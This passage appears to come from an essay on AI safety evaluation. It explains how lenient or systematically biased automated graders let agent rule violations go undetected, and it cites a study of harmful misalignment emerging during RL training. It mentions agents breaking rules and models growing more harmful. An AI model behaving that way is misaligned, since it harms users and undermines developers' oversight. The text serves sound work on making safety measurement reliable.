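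When a grader checks whether an agent obeyed its rules, every false pass is a missed violation. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its runs and a developer grades 300 of them. A perfect grader has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. The chance falls to 78% if the grader misses half of the violations, and to 53% if it misses three quarters. Grading 600 runs would make up for missing half, but only if the misses are random. If the grader always overlooks the same kind of violation, grading more runs won't reveal it.

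The same lenient grader could therefore make a model look both more capable and better behaved than it is. A developer can't assume that the grader's errors will overstate risk in every part of a safety assessment.

Percent agreement doesn't show whether a grader's errors are mostly lenient or mostly strict, so a safety report should also include who supplied the reference labels, how many violations or failures were among them, and how often the grader made each kind of error. Benchmark developers often leave out this kind of information. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found that the developers of eight didn't acknowledge weaknesses in the design or implementation.

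*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports more about its grader. Its three authors rated 150 responses for harmfulness without seeing the grader's scores. Those scores agreed with the authors' ratings almost as well as the authors agreed with one another (0.79 against 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa), but the grader seemed to rate some kinds of response as less harmful than the authors did. They therefore used it to track changes during training, not to measure the absolute level of harm.

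A grader used this way can help show whether training made a model more harmful, but not whether the model is safe enough to release. Even the measured change is reliable only if the grader's errors stay the same as the model changes, and in the experiment with GPT-4o-mini the errors grew during training. Rating new samples by hand at several points in training would show whether the grader's errors are changing.
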